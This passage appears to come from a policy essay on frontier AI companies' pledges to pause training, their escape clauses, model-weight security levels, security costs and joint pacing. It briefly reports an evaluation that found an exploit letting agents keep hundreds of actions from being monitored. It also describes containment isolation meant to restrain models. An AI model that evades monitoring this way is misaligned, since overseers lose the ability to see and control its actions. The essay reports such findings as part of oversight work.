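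OpenAI's version is the hardest to use, because a company can rarely confirm how well a rival protects its systems. A company could also meet the last condition by being more protective than a careless rival, and still be easy to steal from.

All these clauses are more likely to apply when a safeguard takes a long time to build. A rival three months behind will probably reach the same capability three months into the pause. Unless the rival has also built the slow safeguards, the paused developer can then invoke its escape clause. In practice, an escape clause limits a pause to roughly the developer's lead, however long the safeguard takes.

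The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint does little good if others are careless. That depends on how careless they are. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each company has an independent 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. If one company makes theft impossible, the chance falls to 34 percent. If instead all five cut their individual risk to 1 percent, it falls to 5 percent.

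One company's security effort still helps if its rivals have moderate security, but it achieves almost nothing if one rival is 90 percent likely to have its weights stolen, because a thief will very probably get a dangerous model anyway. So Google DeepMind's claim that its measures protect society only if "all relevant organizations" match them is too strong in the first case and about right in the second. The claim also doesn't apply to a developer that is alone at the frontier, because its weights are the only ones worth stealing until a rival catches up.

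### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, which had been subject to an escape clause. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky's main reasons for the change were that a pause could last years and that this prospect put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models.

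Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a company can pull others towards safer practices by competing for staff and customers, and that this works best when the company is in front. On that view, a long pause would reduce Anthropic's influence as well as its revenue.

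AI Lab Watch had predicted that companies would probably abandon their policies, so readers who agreed saw Anthropic's rewrite as confirmation. Tech Trenches objects that, under the terms that replaced the pledge, Anthropic both sets the conditions for ending a pause and judges whether they have been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

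In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees about the pause itself. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then make a strong effort to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations fail, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

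Lifland doesn't claim that a developer could sustain a pause alone. He and Amodei differ mostly on how much safety work remains and on whether others would follow a developer that stopped first. There is little evidence on the second question. OpenAI's leaders published their proposal for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's essay, so a move by one company can draw a quick response, but publishing a proposal is a much smaller commitment than matching a delay.

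Anthropic also carried out its longest known training pause nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. This is some evidence that the pledge mattered less than its defenders thought, at least for short pauses. A binding pledge would matter most in a pause long enough that the company wanted to end it early, and no company has been through such a pause.

### The exception for insiders

A company can also avoid a pause by changing what counts as ready. The blog AI Lab Watch accuses Anthropic of doing this in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard on insiders. The blog says Anthropic made the change at the last minute, "presumably" because it had to meet the standard and could not do so under the old wording.

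The blog argues that the exception is wider than it sounds. It covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which probably means many employees. Many attackers can take over an employee's account or computer, so a system open to many insiders is also open to many outsiders.

The timing fits the blog's explanation, but it would also fit Anthropic's description of the revision as minor. To settle this, an auditor would have to test Anthropic's May 2025 controls against the earlier text. Protection against insiders depends on vetting, strict access rules and having two people present, which are among the slower safeguards to put in place. If the blog is right, Anthropic met its date by dropping part of the standard that it could not have satisfied in time.

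### What the companies plan to build

Of the twelve policies METR surveyed in December 2025, all but Naver's include measures to secure model weights. The plans of the three leading American developers differ a good deal.

| Company | Published plan | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers; since February 2026, a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of fixed higher levels | When, if ever, its security will stop states |
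| Google DeepMind | From about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the capability | Whether it will act if rivals do not |
| OpenAI | A "high" security standard; a "critical" one still to be written | Which attackers the standard should stop |

ASL-3 does not cover protection against state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic used to say that its next level would protect the weights against states, but AI Lab Watch doubted that the company was on track to provide that protection by 2027. The roadmap reflects Karnofsky's conclusion that goals motivate a company only if it can reach them.

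In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing third-party software with its own, according to UA.News. These measures are substantial, but an outsider can't tell from this list which of RAND's security levels Anthropic has reached.

AI Lab Watch says OpenAI's "high" standard sounds like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI's August requirements go further in one respect, because they are designed so that one compromised workload cannot by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI introduced them mainly to contain its own models. Strict network isolation also makes weights harder to copy out, so some of the money OpenAI spent on containment should help prevent theft.

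None of these plans reaches SL5, and AI Lab Watch blames the competitive cost of adopting it alone.

### Who bears the cost

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than society would want. First, most of the harm from a theft falls on others, as the earlier example of a foreign state's hidden flaw showed. Second, a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't becomes less competitive, so each waits for the others.

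Little is public about what security costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of a trained model) it monitors. If monitored inference used half of the company's computing power, monitoring would use another tenth. OpenAI also mentions "great cost" and delays to research but gives no figures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said that computing for the investigation into the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding staff time and delay.

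For the largest developers, money is probably not the tightest limit. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News, and Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions. Speed is harder to give up than money. In the risk section of its prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

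Small companies run out of people first. One person told Painter that a 30-person developer might have to halt its research, though Painter had not observed such a case. This is plausible, because a team that size could not design shielded rooms and vet staff while training models. Perhaps more importantly, Painter found that companies' security experts knew their field well and mostly wanted to know what other companies had committed to. If companies base their security budgets on each other's, they can all keep spending little for a long time, but one visible increase could lead the others to spend more.

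Nevo's two reasons call for different remedies. In an invented example, strong security costs each company $1 billion a year, and a company that adopts it alone also loses $2 billion in business to its rivals. Without strong security, theft would cost each company an expected $1.5 billion a year and the public much more. No company adopts it alone, because that would cost $3 billion to avoid a $1.5 billion loss. If all the companies adopt it together, none loses business to the others and each pays $1 billion to avoid the same loss, so an agreement among them is enough.

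If the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, it would refuse even if every rival agreed, because the $1 billion cost is more than it stands to lose. An agreement removes the disadvantage of moving first, but only liability, regulation or public money can give the company a reason to prevent harm that falls on others.

### Facilities, standards and joint pacing

In Nevo's plan, partnerships with companies would run the government-owned SL5 facilities, much as the US Department of Energy's national laboratories work. Companies would then not have to pay for construction, which makes up most of the $1 billion in the example. Small developers would also benefit if the government let them rent space. Working inside such a facility would still slow companies down, so they might stay out unless the government required them to move in. The programme also has a lead time of two to three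 years, assuming the government moves quickly.

Shared standards directly address the competition problem, and they match what Painter saw companies asking for. But AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security, even if it wants to, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners.

Outside evaluators might help with that. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants a law requiring them. In an early trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Evaluators can prove that a company falls short of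 a standard by finding flaws, but to certify that it meets SL4 or SL5, they would need attackers as skilled as a state's.

AI Lab Watch suggests that a company state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, say openly when it falls short, and ask for coordination. A company could do this alone and almost for free. Anthropic's February policy does part of it by including separate recommendations for the whole industry.

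Joint pacing means that companies agree, or a law requires them, to slow down together. A company can accept a much longer wait under joint pacing than it would alone. Amodei wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, about a fifth as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors. The 14-day wait also exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as work on capabilities.

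Amodei's estimates of the leads give a rough limit for each arrangement.

| Who pauses | Who could catch up | Longest pause before that happens |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Other American companies | A few months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | 6 to 12 months |
| American and Chinese companies | Anyone who stays outside or cheats | As long as the agreement holds |

A developer that has prepared well enough to activate its safeguards in six months could just about wait that long if all American companies paused together, but would struggle to do so alone. A developer two years from readiness would need China to take part. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, because nobody is a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe. He similarly concludes that the American lead is nowhere near long enough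 for this.

Weak security can also shorten the time a leading developer can pause. A thief who copies its weights can cut its lead to almost nothing, and any further pause then puts it behind. A government that wants to keep the option of a long pause therefore needs strong weight security before the pause begins, which is another reason to pay for the slow safeguards early.

### What would show that a long pause is possible

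The next evidence may come within weeks. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with progress on security. An extension would show that the company can hold a training run past its planned date despite new shareholders and rivals that have not stopped. Starting on time would be weaker evidence, because the security work may simply have gone well.

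A pause that lasted longer than the company's lead would be more convincing, because the company would then start to lose its position. An outside evaluator would need to know the original schedule, see which work had stopped, and confirm that the safeguards were ready before training resumed. Without that, the length of a single pause would mean little, since a company can call an ordinary delay a pause.

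The best sign that joint pauses can work would be two competitors letting each other's evaluators confirm that they had paused, even for a few weeks. This would test verification, the part of an agreement that companies doubt most. A similar test between the United States and China would matter more but be much harder to arrange.

Spending on security could show sooner than a pause whether a developer can act alone. A developer would be paying for security on its own if it signed contracts for a shielded building, or for chips with the features the SL5 Task Force wants, before any rival did and without government money. Those contracts would produce permits, orders and invoices, which outsiders can check more easily than a training run that did not happen.
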